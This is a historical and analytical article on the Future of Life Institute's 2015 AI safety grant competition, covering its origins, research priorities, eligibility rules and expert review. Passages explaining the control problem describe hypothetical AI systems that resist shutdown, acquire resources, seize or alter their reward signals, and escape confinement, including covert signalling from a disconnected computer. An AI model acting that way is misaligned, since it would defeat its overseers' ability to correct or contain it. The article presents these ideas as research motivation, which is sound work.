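# The Future of Life Institute's 2015 AI Safety Grants: Design, Review and Awards

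## The conference, the open letter and Elon Musk's gift

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a small non-profit in the Boston area, ran an open competition for research on keeping artificial intelligence (AI) safe and useful to society. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, supplied most of the money from a $10 million gift. FLI received almost 300 proposals. On 1 July its president, Max Tegmark, announced in *And the winners are…* (2015) that 37 teams would share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy, which added to Musk's money, describes the competition in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) as the first formal call for proposals in the field.

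The winners proposed very different projects. Some wanted to build systems that learn people's preferences by watching them, others to prove mathematically that a program behaves as specified, and others to study autonomous weapons or the effect of AI on the economy. One could object that funding labour economics leaves less money for studying how people could keep control of a machine more capable than they are. Judging that objection requires knowing something about who ran the competition, how the money arrived and what the field looked like beforehand.

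### A volunteer institute

Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded FLI in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry. Tallinn had co-founded Skype, and Tegmark was a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) describes Aguirre as a cosmologist, Chita-Tegmark as a developmental psychology researcher and Krakovna as a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard. Of these fields, only statistics was close to machine learning, so FLI would need outside experts to judge technical proposals.

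The founders held a launch event at MIT in May 2014. Their mission was wider than AI. *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) describes it as supporting "research and initiatives for safeguarding life". The article is from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, which Tallinn also co-founded. Existential risks are those that threaten the survival of humanity.

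Almost everyone at FLI worked unpaid. FLI singled out Richard Mallah in its annual report, *Making a Difference* (2015), for attending nearly a dozen AI conferences and workshops that year while working full-time at a software firm. Relying on volunteers kept costs low, and FLI spent nothing on fundraising in 2015. Open Philanthropy still thought this reliance "somewhat risky in general", and noted that FLI had no public-relations professional on a grants programme that drew a fair amount of press.

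### Three days in San Juan

FLI's first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Guests arrived on the Friday evening, and three days of talks and discussion followed. FLI counted 79 participants. Tallinn paid for the event. The organisers kept journalists out and applied the Chatham House rule, under which nobody may attribute remarks to a named person without permission. They did not make the meeting public until it was over, according to the LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI* (2015).

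The scientific organising committee came largely from the AI mainstream. Its members, whom FLI lists in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), included all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and both authors of the standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google. The programme had four themes:

- the economic impact of AI, and what might soften its effect on jobs
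- whether and when anyone would build AI at the human level
- the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI able to improve its own design could rapidly leave human ability behind
- law and ethics, from liability for self-driving cars to military systems

Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, alongside Tallinn, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Economics and law each had a session of the same length. The conference's planners had therefore introduced the breadth later seen in the grants before there was any money to divide.

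Thirteen of the 37 people who led winning projects that July also appear in the conference's group photograph, among them Russell, Bostrom and Selman. The field was so small that the people who would travel to such a meeting were also the most likely to have a proposal ready, so the overlap need not mean favouritism.

In FLI's year-end review, *2015*, Conn (2015) recalled that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference and that by the end "essentially everyone had signed the open letter". The director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for years, wrote in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) that he had arrived expecting to argue with sceptics but found a consensus quickly forming. Both organisations had an interest in the conference being seen as a turning point,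 and MIRI published its account the day before opening a fundraiser. The signatures are better evidence, although their meaning is less clear than it seems.

### The open letter

On 11 January, FLI published the letter, which appears on its site as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The text is mild. It says that AI research is progressing steadily and its potential benefits are huge, so it is important to study how to reap them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". A longer accompanying document of research priorities covered topics from computer security to economics and became the basis of the grants programme.

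More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by the day of publication, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and FLI had over 8,600 signatures by the end of the year. The signatories included the leading neural network researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Stephen Hawking and Musk.

A person could sign the open letter without believing that machines might one day escape human control. GiveWell, the charity evaluator whose staff then ran the Open Philanthropy Project, admitted in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) that it did not know how far the signatories meant to endorse research on loss of control. It argued that this hardly mattered, because if they did, outsiders should take the problem more seriously, and if they did not, people well placed to examine the question were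 failing to do so, which was itself a reason to prepare. The second half of this argument is a sensible case for caution, but it no longer relies on the letter as expert testimony. The letter does show that prominent researchers were willing to put their names to research on making AI "robust and beneficial", a phrase broad enough for people who disagreed about superintelligence to endorse.

### The gift and its stated purpose

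Musk's pledge became public on 15 January. Conn places the announcement at the end of the conference, so the participants may have heard of it first. According to the press release, Musk committed the money that day and gave the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He said he agreed with them and wanted to support research "aimed at keeping AI beneficial for humanity", as Siegel (2015) reported in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. MIRI similarly described the gift as a response to how quickly AI researchers were taking up the subject. Musk had been drawing attention to Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence, but the public case for the gift relied on the researchers and their letter.

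FLI agreed to run a worldwide competition for the money. Krakovna promised that anybody could apply and that the best ideas would win, whether they came from academia, industry or elsewhere. However, Consumerist's *Elon Musk Donates $10M To Help Save Humankind From The Robots* (2015) reported that most of the money would go to AI researchers. According to CSER (2015), the majority would go to "direct AI technical research" and the rest to AI-related work involving economics, law, ethics and policy. These descriptions differ slightly, since an AI researcher can also write about ethics. Under either one, Musk and FLI had publicly set aside a share for other disciplines a week before the call opened. The money was never reserved for control research, so a grant to an economist in July did not divert it from that purpose.

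Galef (2015) announced in FLI's *January 2015 Newsletter* that applications opened on Thursday 22 January. This first call was to distribute about $6 million of the $10 million.

### How little money there had been

A $6 million programme is modest by the standards of academic science, but it was large for research on risks from advanced AI. GiveWell estimated in August 2015 that the two main organisations in the field, MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, each had a budget of about $1 million a year. It based this on $1,237,557 in contributions to MIRI in 2014 and roughly £700,000 for the Oxford institute in 2013. Musk's whole gift therefore equalled about five years of their combined budgets. The first call alone, spread over projects of up to three years, came to about $2 million a year, as much as the two organisations had between them.

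According to MIRI, fewer than five people in the world were working full-time in the summer of 2014 on AI alignment, the task of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend. A year later, MIRI's own research team had three members.

The Oxford institute's budget overstates its spending on AI, because it studied existential risks of every kind. GiveWell's table, on the other hand, understates the total. It has no figures for several new organisations, and it leaves out university research on program verification or computer security, which had its own funding and which FLI would also welcome in its call. The comparison holds for work that people did because they were worried about advanced AI, and even a minority share of Musk's money could be a large increase for that work.

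### The control problem

They were worried about the control problem, which Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do". The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) quoted this definition the day after the pledge. By "superintelligence", Bostrom means a machine far better than humans at nearly all mental work. More generally, the control problem is how to keep a system that may exceed human abilities acting as its makers intend, and open to correction when it does not.

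A machine could cause harm by doing exactly what its goal specifies, without malice or any misunderstanding of its instructions. In one of Bostrom's examples, a system with the goal of making people happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

Russell gave the general form of the argument, which GiveWell quoted with approval. Suppose a system optimises over *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. The system will give up any amount of the remaining variables for the slightest gain in the ones that count, and it will often push them to extreme values. For example, a factory controller scored only on output will dump waste in the nearby river if doing so adds even one unit of output, because the river's cleanliness is not part of its score. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system will also prefer to keep itself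 running and to acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. Correcting such a system is therefore part of the problem, since it cannot finish its task if it is switched off.

GiveWell described several conditions for the argument to hold. The machine must act as an agent, predicting the consequences of possible actions, scoring them and picking the best. It must also reason across many domains, since a program that only reads scientific papers and suggests experiments has fewer ways to take over. Such narrower tools might come first and change the situation. Progress from below human ability to above it might also be slow enough for people to adjust, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to get from the level of strong amateurs to beating every human. GiveWell still thought the risk was plausible and the stakes high enough to justify preparing.

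### Value learning

Value learning is one response to the problem that nobody can write down everything that matters. An AI system infers what people want from their behaviour or judgements, instead of receiving a fixed goal. The best-known technique in 2015 was inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward and the system works out how to earn it, whereas the inverse version observes actions and infers the reward that would explain them.

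In an essay that GiveWell quoted at length, Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, explained why learning values is harder than learning facts. A system can detect false beliefs when its predictions fail, but it may get no such signal about wrong values, since it can predict everything correctly and still pursue the wrong thing. Human behaviour is also a poor guide to human values. For example, a system that watched a smoker who badly wants to quit might conclude that the smoker values cigarettes. Steinhardt therefore wanted more theory on when a learner can correctly infer something it observes only indirectly.

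### Near-term and long-term work

Near-term safety work deals with AI systems that exist or soon will. Its questions include who pays when a self-driving car crashes, how to stop attackers from manipulating a program, and whether to ban some autonomous weapons. Long-term work deals with systems that would match or exceed people at most kinds of thinking. The terms refer to the systems being studied, not to when the research happens, so a mathematician can do long-term work today.

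In 2015 many people doubted that work on AI risk should start so early. GiveWell described the objection that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and that researchers closer to the time, who would understand them better, might do the important work themselves and make early efforts redundant. GiveWell countered that progress might be faster. In a survey, many AI researchers had given a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs within ten years. A research field also takes a long time to grow, so there is reason to start before the need is urgent.

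Some research helps with both near-term problems and long-term safety. Calibration, a system's ability to tell its reliable predictions from its unreliable ones, is useful in a present-day image classifier and might later let a much more powerful machine recognise when to stop and ask a person. GiveWell's advisers expected a good deal of such overlap. Where it exists, a grant for a near-term problem can also benefit long-term safety, though the extent of the overlap has to be judged project by project.

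### From January to July 2015

- **2–5 January:** FLI holds its conference in San Juan.
- **11 January:** FLI publishes the open letter.
- **15 January:** Musk's gift of $10 million becomes public.
- **22 January:** FLI opens applications for about $6 million of it.
- **1 March:** Initial proposals are due.
- **17 May:** Full proposals are due from the applicants still in the running.
- **Late June:** The review panel meets and settles the allocations.
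- **1 July:** FLI announces the 37 recommended awards.

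## "Robust and beneficial": the research the call would pay for

FLI took the phrase "robust and beneficial" from the open letter and used it to decide which research its grants could fund. The full call, FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), limited funding to research that would help maximise the benefit of AI to society. Projects had to focus explicitly on making AI "more robust and/or beneficial", not on "the standard goal of making AI more capable". FLI considered AI beneficial if it is good for society, and robust if the benefits are guaranteed, in the sense that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

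The "and/or" meant that a project needed only one of the two qualities. An economist could apply to study unemployment without working on software, and a mathematician could apply to prove a program correct without considering what people would use it for. "Beneficial" alone would exclude very little, since someone building a better image classifier can always point out that it will help doctors. The test excludes projects mainly by ruling out capability research.

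The exclusion applies to a project's focus, not to all its effects. Recognising pedestrians in fog makes a self-driving car safer and also better at driving, and FLI had no rule against such improvements as a by-product. But an applicant can easily describe an ordinary AI project as safety research, so reviewers had to judge whether the stated aim really explained the proposed work.

The word "guaranteed" set a standard that hardly any research on learning systems could meet. For its 2018 round, FLI asked only that the benefits "have some guarantees". The research it suggested in 2015 was already more modest: making machine learning systems easier to interpret, making high-confidence claims about how AI systems will behave, and ensuring that autonomous systems "fail gracefully". These examples appeared in a short version of the call that Hibbard forwarded to a mailing list that February (*Request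 for proposals*, 2015).

### Priority for advanced AI

Among eligible proposals, FLI gave priority to research that would keep AI robust and beneficial "even if it comes to greatly supersede current capabilities". A project could earn this priority by studying advanced AI directly, or by solving a near-term problem if that was likely to be an important first step towards a long-term solution.

The abstracts in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* cover both future and present-day AI. One team wanted to map the steps by which people might build superintelligence. Another wanted to make prediction software less confident when new cases differ from past ones. Present-day systems can stay too confident in such cases, a fault that could do more damage in a powerful system.

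The clause was a preference, not a condition, and FLI attached no weight to it. A proposal about present-day systems with no link to advanced AI could still win on its other merits. The "first step" route was also broad, because almost any research on reliability might help with later systems. How well it filtered proposals depended on how much explanation reviewers demanded.

The Future of Life Institute's research priorities document, the longer text that accompanied the open letter, explains the reasoning behind the clause. Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the Future of Humanity Institute researcher Daniel Dewey wrote it. They accepted that researchers disagreed widely about whether anyone would soon build AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks, but argued that few could confidently call the chance negligible. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as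 "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. They argued that a non-negligible probability was enough to justify a modest investment, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire.

The comparison with insurance is a good argument for spending something on safety research, but it is less helpful in deciding which research to fund. Unlike an insurance policy, which pays out when the house burns down, research done decades early may turn out to be useless. Open Philanthropy considered this the most significant risk to its own contribution.

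### Verification, validity, security and control

FLI took its four computer science headings from the research priorities document. The headings are easiest to understand through the form of a mathematical proof about an AI system. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark described such a proof as showing that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. For a self-driving car, φ might be that the road is dry and the brakes work, and ψ that the car stops within a certain distance.

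Verification means proving that such a statement is true or, in the call's words, answering the question "Did I build the system right?" The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers checked it mathematically against a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. AI is harder to verify than ordinary software, which runs on a machine whose workings the programmer knows. A robot, for example, acts in surroundings that its designer knows only in part.

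The problem is harder for systems that learn. In statistical theory, "probably approximately correct" bounds state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learned rule will be wrong on no more than a fraction ε of new cases. Most of these bounds assume simplified conditions, such as new cases that come from the same source as the training examples. Even then, a meaningful guarantee can require more examples than is practical.

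Advanced AI systems that rewrite themselves pose a further problem. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove in the obvious way that a similar system is reliable, so a machine that relies on proofs may be unable to show that its improved successor is safe.

A system proven to meet its requirement can still be harmful, because the assumption φ may be false in the real world or the requirement ψ may be the wrong one. These are problems of validity ("Did I build the right system?"). Russell, Dewey and Tegmark used the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. No proof can rule out such mistakes in general, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" against which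 to check ψ. A similar error could lead a more capable system to seize control of its reward signal. Validity also covers value learning, a way to obtain better requirements than people can write down.

Security research deals with people who deliberately interfere. Verified low-level software could prevent many flaws like Heartbleed, a bug discovered in 2014 that let attackers read the memory of web servers. Attackers can also corrupt the data from which a system learns, and one FLI grant funded software to measure this vulnerability. An advanced AI system might itself be the attacker, so Russell, Dewey and Tegmark included research on "containers" that would limit what an untrusted system can do.

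The last heading, control, covers what people can do when a running system goes wrong. One present-day problem is deciding when a partly automated car should return the steering to its driver, and how to do so safely. The long-term problem starts from the argument that a system pursuing a task has a reason to avoid being switched off. The document suggests looking for ways to design systems that do not resist shutdown or changes to their goals, which researchers call "corrigible".

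"Control" is a narrower term here than in Bostrom's "control problem". Keeping a superhuman system acting as its makers intend falls mostly under validity, confining it falls under security, and only keeping it open to correction falls under control. A count of the proposals under the control heading would therefore leave out much of the work on the control problem, including all of value learning.

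### Law, economics, education and a policy centre

Under law and ethics, FLI listed liability for autonomous systems, bans on some kinds of autonomous weapons, and privacy as AI gets better at interpreting surveillance footage and emails. It also asked how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain, expensive property damage. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark noted that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, manufacturers might still face 20,000 lawsuits. That prospect might lead a carmaker to hold back a technology that would save lives.

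The economic topics were forecasting which jobs AI would replace, policies for the labour market, and how a society with little employment could flourish. On the last topic, the research priorities document cited groups that have lived securely without needing to work, from ancient aristocrats to many citizens of Qatar. Their experience may not apply to people who lose their jobs, since unemployment is closely linked to unhappiness and isolation in a way that leisure is not. Research could investigate which policies and social norms determine whether people without work flourish.

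FLI also invited proposals for education and outreach, such as summer or winter schools for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in AI, or short non-technical courses for journalists, policymakers and philanthropists. The call was nominally limited to research, and the research priorities document has no heading for education. The case for including it was that so few people worked in the field that training more could matter as much as funding another project.

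All these topics were for project grants. FLI asked separately for proposals to set up a centre on AI policy, including forecasting. Applicants had to consider three questions:

- What policies are possible? They might be global, national or internal to an organisation, mandatory or voluntary, and aimed at software, hardware, projects or individuals.
- How should one judge a policy? FLI suggested asking whether anyone could verify and enforce it, whether it would reduce risk without stifling useful technology, whether governments or companies would adopt it, and whether it could adapt to change.
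- Which policies do best by those standards?

FLI expected most of the work to go into the last question, because it required detailed forecasts of how AI would develop under each policy. This made the centre closer to long-term safety than its place outside computer science might suggest. An unenforceable rule about advanced AI is of little use, and working out which rules can be enforced takes political and legal as well as technical knowledge.

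### Whose agendas fed the call

The research priorities document grew out of the San Juan conference. János Kramár and Richard Mallah contributed heavily to the first version, and participants commented on it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark presented their agenda as a continuation of earlier work, especially a panel on long-term AI futures that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened in 2008–09. They thanked, among others, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the legal scholar Ryan Calo, the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI.

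For a fuller list of topics, FLI referred applicants to *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which reproduces much of the research priorities document and adds many questions about advanced AI. MIRI's influence is clearer in the survey, which credits MIRI and its researcher Nate Soares for their technical agenda, Muehlhauser for a list of strategic projects, and a joint workshop in Oxford that had analysed and extended MIRI's agenda. The added questions include whether a self-improving system would keep its original goals, and whether an AI on a disconnected computer could communicate through vibrations or fluctuations in its power supply. The survey also has long sections on forecasting, with questions such as when a government might nationalise an AI project.

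The call therefore combined an agenda from mainstream AI, economics and law with one that MIRI had developed largely outside universities. Each of the four headings covered both present-day and superhuman systems, so a specialist in software verification and a MIRI logician could both apply under "verification" even if they disagreed about whether superintelligence was worth discussing.

Some of the people who helped define the subject later won grants. They included Russell and three researchers who had given feedback on the research priorities document: David Parkes of Harvard, Bart Selman of Cornell, and Heather Roff, who studied autonomous weapons. Researchers naturally consider their own questions important, so the agenda probably had room for their projects. But FLI published both documents and told applicants that neither list was complete, so outsiders could see what it wanted and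 propose something else.

### "Complement, not supplement"

FLI also required that its money "complement, not supplement, conventional funding" by paying for research that would otherwise not happen because it was long-term, non-commercial, speculative or outside the mainstream. FLI predicted that a rigorous proposal suited to its programme would generally be a poor candidate for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the Pentagon's research agency DARPA or corporate research, "and vice versa".

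Tegmark had experience of this approach. Physics Today's *Foundational Questions Institute* (2005) reports that he launched and directed an organisation of that name (FQxI) to fund research in physics and cosmology. FQxI's *FAQs*, on its current website, describe its grants as filling "a gap, not a shortfall", make nearly the same prediction about the NSF as FLI's call, and use the same phrases about impact per dollar. FLI therefore seems to have adapted its call from the physics programme or from a common template.

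The prediction had not been especially accurate in physics. When the institute announced its first awards, the physicist Sean Carroll praised the list in *Foundational Questioners Announced* but thought that almost all the proposals could have won money from the NSF, the Department of Energy or NASA, if perhaps with more difficulty. This was a quick impression, not the result of a study, but he knew the field, and the winners included well-known string theorists and cosmologists with conventional careers.

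Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the winning AI projects would have found funding elsewhere, but far from clear that most would. This is consistent with FLI's prediction, which allowed for "inevitable overlaps". The overlap was probably greatest in near-term verification and security. The research priorities document cites two DARPA programmes as examples of valuable work in those areas, and a proposal to extend either one could have met FLI's subject requirement and also been a natural candidate for DARPA funding.

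FLI did ask finalists to list their current and pending funding, which could help reviewers notice such cases. But the eight factors it listed for judging impact did not include whether someone else would pay. The rule probably had more effect as a guide to what FLI hoped for than as a way to exclude applicants.

### Safer, more capable or both

Some applicants said it was unclear what research was eligible. Open Philanthropy thought this was somewhat expected for such a new subject. More examples would not have removed the uncertainty entirely, because some advances make AI both safer and more capable.

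Stefano Ermon of Stanford received $250,000 for a project of this kind. A self-driving car has to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a pedestrian will step into the road. Exact methods are too slow for large problems, while faster, approximate methods usually come with no guarantee of accuracy. Ermon proposed a method that would be "both scalable" and able to certify its own accuracy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents* (2023). The institute's *How Self-Driving Cars Use Probability* describes the project's purpose as making autonomous systems safer and more reliable by improving how they reason.

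Scalability increases capability, since it lets a system reason about situations that were previously too complex. The certificate increases robustness and distinguishes the proposal from ordinary research on faster approximation. The project therefore passes the test of subject, though it would have failed a stricter test that ruled out any gain in capability. The certificate covers only the calculation, not the model of the world behind it, so a car could compute a precise answer from a mistaken idea of how pedestrians behave. In the research priorities document's terms, the assumptions φ could still be false.

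Ermon's case for priority was weaker. His summary is about "next-generation autonomous agents" such as self-driving cars. The only superhuman performance it mentions is that of existing programs in domains such as chess, so the project could qualify only as a first step. Companies developing self-driving cars also had an obvious interest in the result, which makes the project a doubtful example of research that nobody else would fund.

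Parkes's project, for which FLI recommended $200,000, concerned a different problem, which was how to construct rewards for individual AIs "such that the combined system is well behaved" (quoted in Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher David Parkes*). Kumar's example is a car turning left across traffic, with separate systems for steering, braking and detecting obstacles. Each system has its own objective, but they must cooperate to avoid a crash. Parkes wanted to apply mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules, such as those for auctions, under which self-interested participants produce a good overall result.

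Cooperation between a car's parts makes the car safer, but the car also needs it to work at all. Better coordination would similarly help a company whose trading programs interfere with one another, whether or not the public benefited. The theory is neutral about whose goals the rules should serve, and FLI wanted to move beyond this neutrality in existing AI techniques. Parkes addressed this by aiming for AIs that act in ways that are good for society as well as for the AI system. On that description the project is about beneficial AI, but the benefit comes from the choice of goal rather than the mathematics.

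Parkes's project had a better claim to priority than Ermon's, since Parkes had in mind a future with a "massive number" of AIs under different owners, and *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* specifically mentions mechanism design as a possible way to control AI systems. Mechanism design assumes that participants respond to the rules as written. A very capable system might find it easier to alter its rewards than to earn them, so the method could at most be part of a solution to the control problem. Conventional funders have since become interested, and the British government's AI Security Institute now supports research led by the economist Dirk Bergemann on mechanism design for alignment and control.

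Selman's award, only $24,950, was for analysing whether AI could go from human to superhuman ability, and how quickly, for different kinds of thinking. The research would not directly change any AI system. Selman planned to use computational complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. This growth determines whether faster hardware would bring rapid progress on a task or very little. For example, if a task takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size *n*, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle problems only about ten units larger, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. If the task takes *n*² steps, the same computer can handle problems about 32 times as large.

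Such a forecast does not by itself make AI safer or more capable. Selman argued that knowing how fast superhuman AI might arrive would help people prepare for it. The same knowledge could help a developer choose where to invest, since *AI Researcher Bart Selman* (Kumar, 2016) describes the method as identifying the areas where advances are easiest and therefore most probable. The project fits the test of subject poorly if that test is read literally, but it fits the priority clause very well because it is entirely about advanced AI.

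FLI had nevertheless given applicants good reason to think that such work was eligible. The research priorities document lists forecasting an intelligence explosion as a long-term topic in its section on control. It also quotes the AAAI panel, which Selman had chaired with Eric Horvitz. The panel's members were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion, but some recommended the kind of technical research that Selman's project did, on how likely one was and what form it might take.

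But complexity theory may be a poor guide to the date. Its best-known results concern the hardest cases of a problem, and practical systems often do much better. Selman himself told Kumar that in about 25 years the best reasoning programs had gone from combining 200 or 300 facts to combining millions, even though logical reasoning is classed as a hard problem in complexity theory.

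## "Impact per dollar" and expert review: from about 300 proposals to 37 awards

A project on an eligible subject still had to compete on value for money. FLI told applicants that it would rate proposals by their "expected positive impact per dollar", and it listed eight factors:

1. intellectual merit, scientific rigour and originality
2. the likelihood of success multiplied by its importance
3. the chance of opening fruitful new lines of research
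4. feasibility in the time available
5. the qualifications of the lead researcher and team for the topic
6. the part a grant might play in someone's career
7. cost-effectiveness, with tight budgets encouraged
8. the potential to reach other researchers and the public

Ranking proposals by impact per dollar is a sensible way to spend a fixed budget. Suppose proposal *i* would produce value *vᵢ* at cost *cᵢ*, and the funder wants to maximize total value. If each proposal is small compared with the budget, the funder can get close to that maximum by funding proposals in descending order of *vᵢ*/*cᵢ* until the money runs out. A $20,000 project with a tenth of the value of a $400,000 project would rank above it, because it produces twice as much value per dollar.

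Estimating *vᵢ* is the hard part, because nobody in 2015 could measure how much a paper on value learning would reduce the risk from advanced AI. Reviewers therefore had to judge impact from the eight factors, which FLI presented without weights and only as examples of what mattered.

### Where the factors conflict

The second factor is an expected value. A project with a 5% chance of a result worth 100 units has an expected value of 5, slightly more than a project with a 90% chance of a result worth 5 units. So FLI said it could support high-risk research if the potential payoff was also very high. But the fourth factor, feasibility, also depends on the chance of success, so a reviewer who scored each factor separately and added the scores would penalise the riskier project twice and rank the safer one higher. FLI also advised applicants to say which papers, software or events they would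 produce each year, which is much easier for predictable work.

The criteria of qualifications and career development can conflict. A well-known professor has strong qualifications, but one more grant will hardly change their career, whereas it might allow a recent graduate to enter the field. The subject was so new that few people of any age had published on the exact topic, so FLI did not require relevant publications and said it wanted researchers to move into areas where they had not had opportunities before. According to the FAQ for its call, *An International Request for Proposals*, FLI also accepted lead researchers without academic credentials, though reviewers would still consider their qualifications.

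A tight budget raises impact per dollar only if the team can still do the work. Open Philanthropy was later surprised that many of the three-year projects cost only about $60,000 a year on average, less than it would expect to pay for one graduate student. Some teams may have had low costs. Others may have added a small grant to research they were already doing, in which case FLI would have been getting less for its money than the low price suggested.

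### A design borrowed from physics

Tegmark and Aguirre had already used this method at FQxI, the physics funder they founded. Its 2013 call on the "Physics of Information", preserved in Mladiinfo's *Call for Proposals, Physics of Information*, lists the same eight factors in the same order and in almost the same words. Applicants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words, and those invited to continue sent up to 15 pages and the names of three possible referees. FLI kept all of this for its project grants.

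It also kept FQxI's financial arrangement. For the 2013 programme, FQxI ran the call and chose the winners, while a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation checked the recipients and paid them, according to the Templeton Foundation's page about the grant. FLI used a similar donor-advised fund at the same foundation. The donor to such a fund formally only advises on where the money should go, which is why FLI announced "recommended" awards in July.

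Copying a tested procedure made sense for FLI, a volunteer organisation in a hurry. FQxI's *Large Grants* page shows that FQxI had run open calls in 2006, 2008, 2010 and 2013. But by the time of the 2013 call, it had recommended a little over $7.6 million in total, and FLI was about to distribute nearly as much in a single round.

FLI also made the reviewers' task harder in two ways. FQxI had judged proposals by "scientific impact per dollar", so its reviewers mostly compared physics projects with each other. FLI changed "scientific" to "positive", so its panel had to compare a method for verifying software with a study of weapons law or a summer school. FLI also allowed only three weeks between the first deadline and the invitations, compared with about six at FQxI.

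### From a short summary to a full proposal

Applicants had 38 days between the opening of the call and the first deadline on 1 March. For a project grant, they sent the 300-to-500-word summary, a budget outline of up to 200 words and a CV. Applicants for a center grant could write up to 1,000 words. Independent researchers did not need an institution at this stage, and anyone could submit several ideas, although FLI would invite at most one full proposal from each lead researcher. The short first stage probably attracted people who would not have written 15 pages without an invitation. Kaj Sotala, who eventually won the smallest award, had been unsure whether to apply but reasoned that the first stage did not commit him to anything.

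FLI received about 300 applications requesting about $100 million in total. Outside experts screened them, and FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter to continue, as Tegmark (2015) reported on 30 March in *AI grant results*. FLI generally gave project applicants little feedback at this stage, but gave center applicants much more.

Full proposals were due on 17 May. They could be up to 15 pages for a project and 20 for a center, with a detailed budget, an abstract for specialists and a summary for lay readers. Outside experts reviewed them confidentially. The panel then met in late June to rank the proposals and adjust their budgets, and FLI announced the result on 1 July. FLI had set no quotas by field, so the panel had to compare computer science proposals with those in law and economics.

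FLI also planned to review multi-year grants annually, and expected its committee to stop some, reduce some and offer more money to others. The reviews would give FLI a chance to correct mistakes in its initial selection, which is particularly useful when nobody can predict well which projects will succeed.

### The odds of winning

| | Applied or requested | Successful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
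| Initial proposals | about 300 | 37 | about 12% |
| Invited applicants | about 75 | 37 | about 50% |
| Money | $100–105 million | $7.1 million | about 7% |

FLI's annual report gives the total awarded and the higher figure for the money requested, $105 million. By these figures, the average request was about $350,000 and the average award about $192,000. The panel may have preferred cheaper proposals or cut the budgets of expensive ones, and finalists may have lowered their own requests.

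FLI funded a smaller share of proposals overall than the NSF, which funded 20–22% in 2004–2008, according to *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding*. But most of FLI's unsuccessful applicants had written only a page or two. Those who went on to write a full proposal had about an even chance of an award, or slightly better after some finalists withdrew.

### Sixteen reviewers

FLI counted 16 grant reviewers in its annual report but did not publish their names. It said it was following standard practice in protecting the identities of outside reviewers. It described the first-round reviewers as experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors, with some from industry. Open Philanthropy, however, disclosed that one of its advisers, Dario Amodei, joined the review panel.

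Anonymity lets reviewers criticise famous colleagues they may soon meet at a conference, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how many of the 16 reviewers knew the literature on the control problem or worked on neural networks. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers told it that some applicants were worried about the panel's composition, but Open Philanthropy did not record what the applicants objected to.

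If the same 16 reviewers handled both rounds, the workload was manageable. With three readers per proposal, each reviewer would have read about 56 summaries in March and about 14 full proposals (roughly 210 pages) in May and June. Peer review was also cheap for FLI, taking no more than 2% of its $2.9 million budget for 2015, or about $58,000.

Open Philanthropy considered the panel strong and thought the decisions consistently followed the quality of the proposals, without undue preference for either mainstream academics or established safety researchers. Its staff had access to all the proposals and the panel's written reports to inform this opinion, but Open Philanthropy was not an independent observer, since it took part in the decisions and helped fund the grants.

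Open Philanthropy was less impressed with an earlier estimate of the number of high-quality proposals, which FLI gave it after polling reviewers at the end of the first round. When its own staff and advisers read the applications, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied. FLI was hoping for a donation at the time and had a reason to be optimistic, but the difference also suggests that informed readers could disagree about how good the field's first proposals were.

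### Small budgets and withdrawals

FLI capped overhead, the part of a grant that a university keeps for its general costs, at 15%. Some applicants also complained that they did not know whether or when to negotiate this with their institutions.

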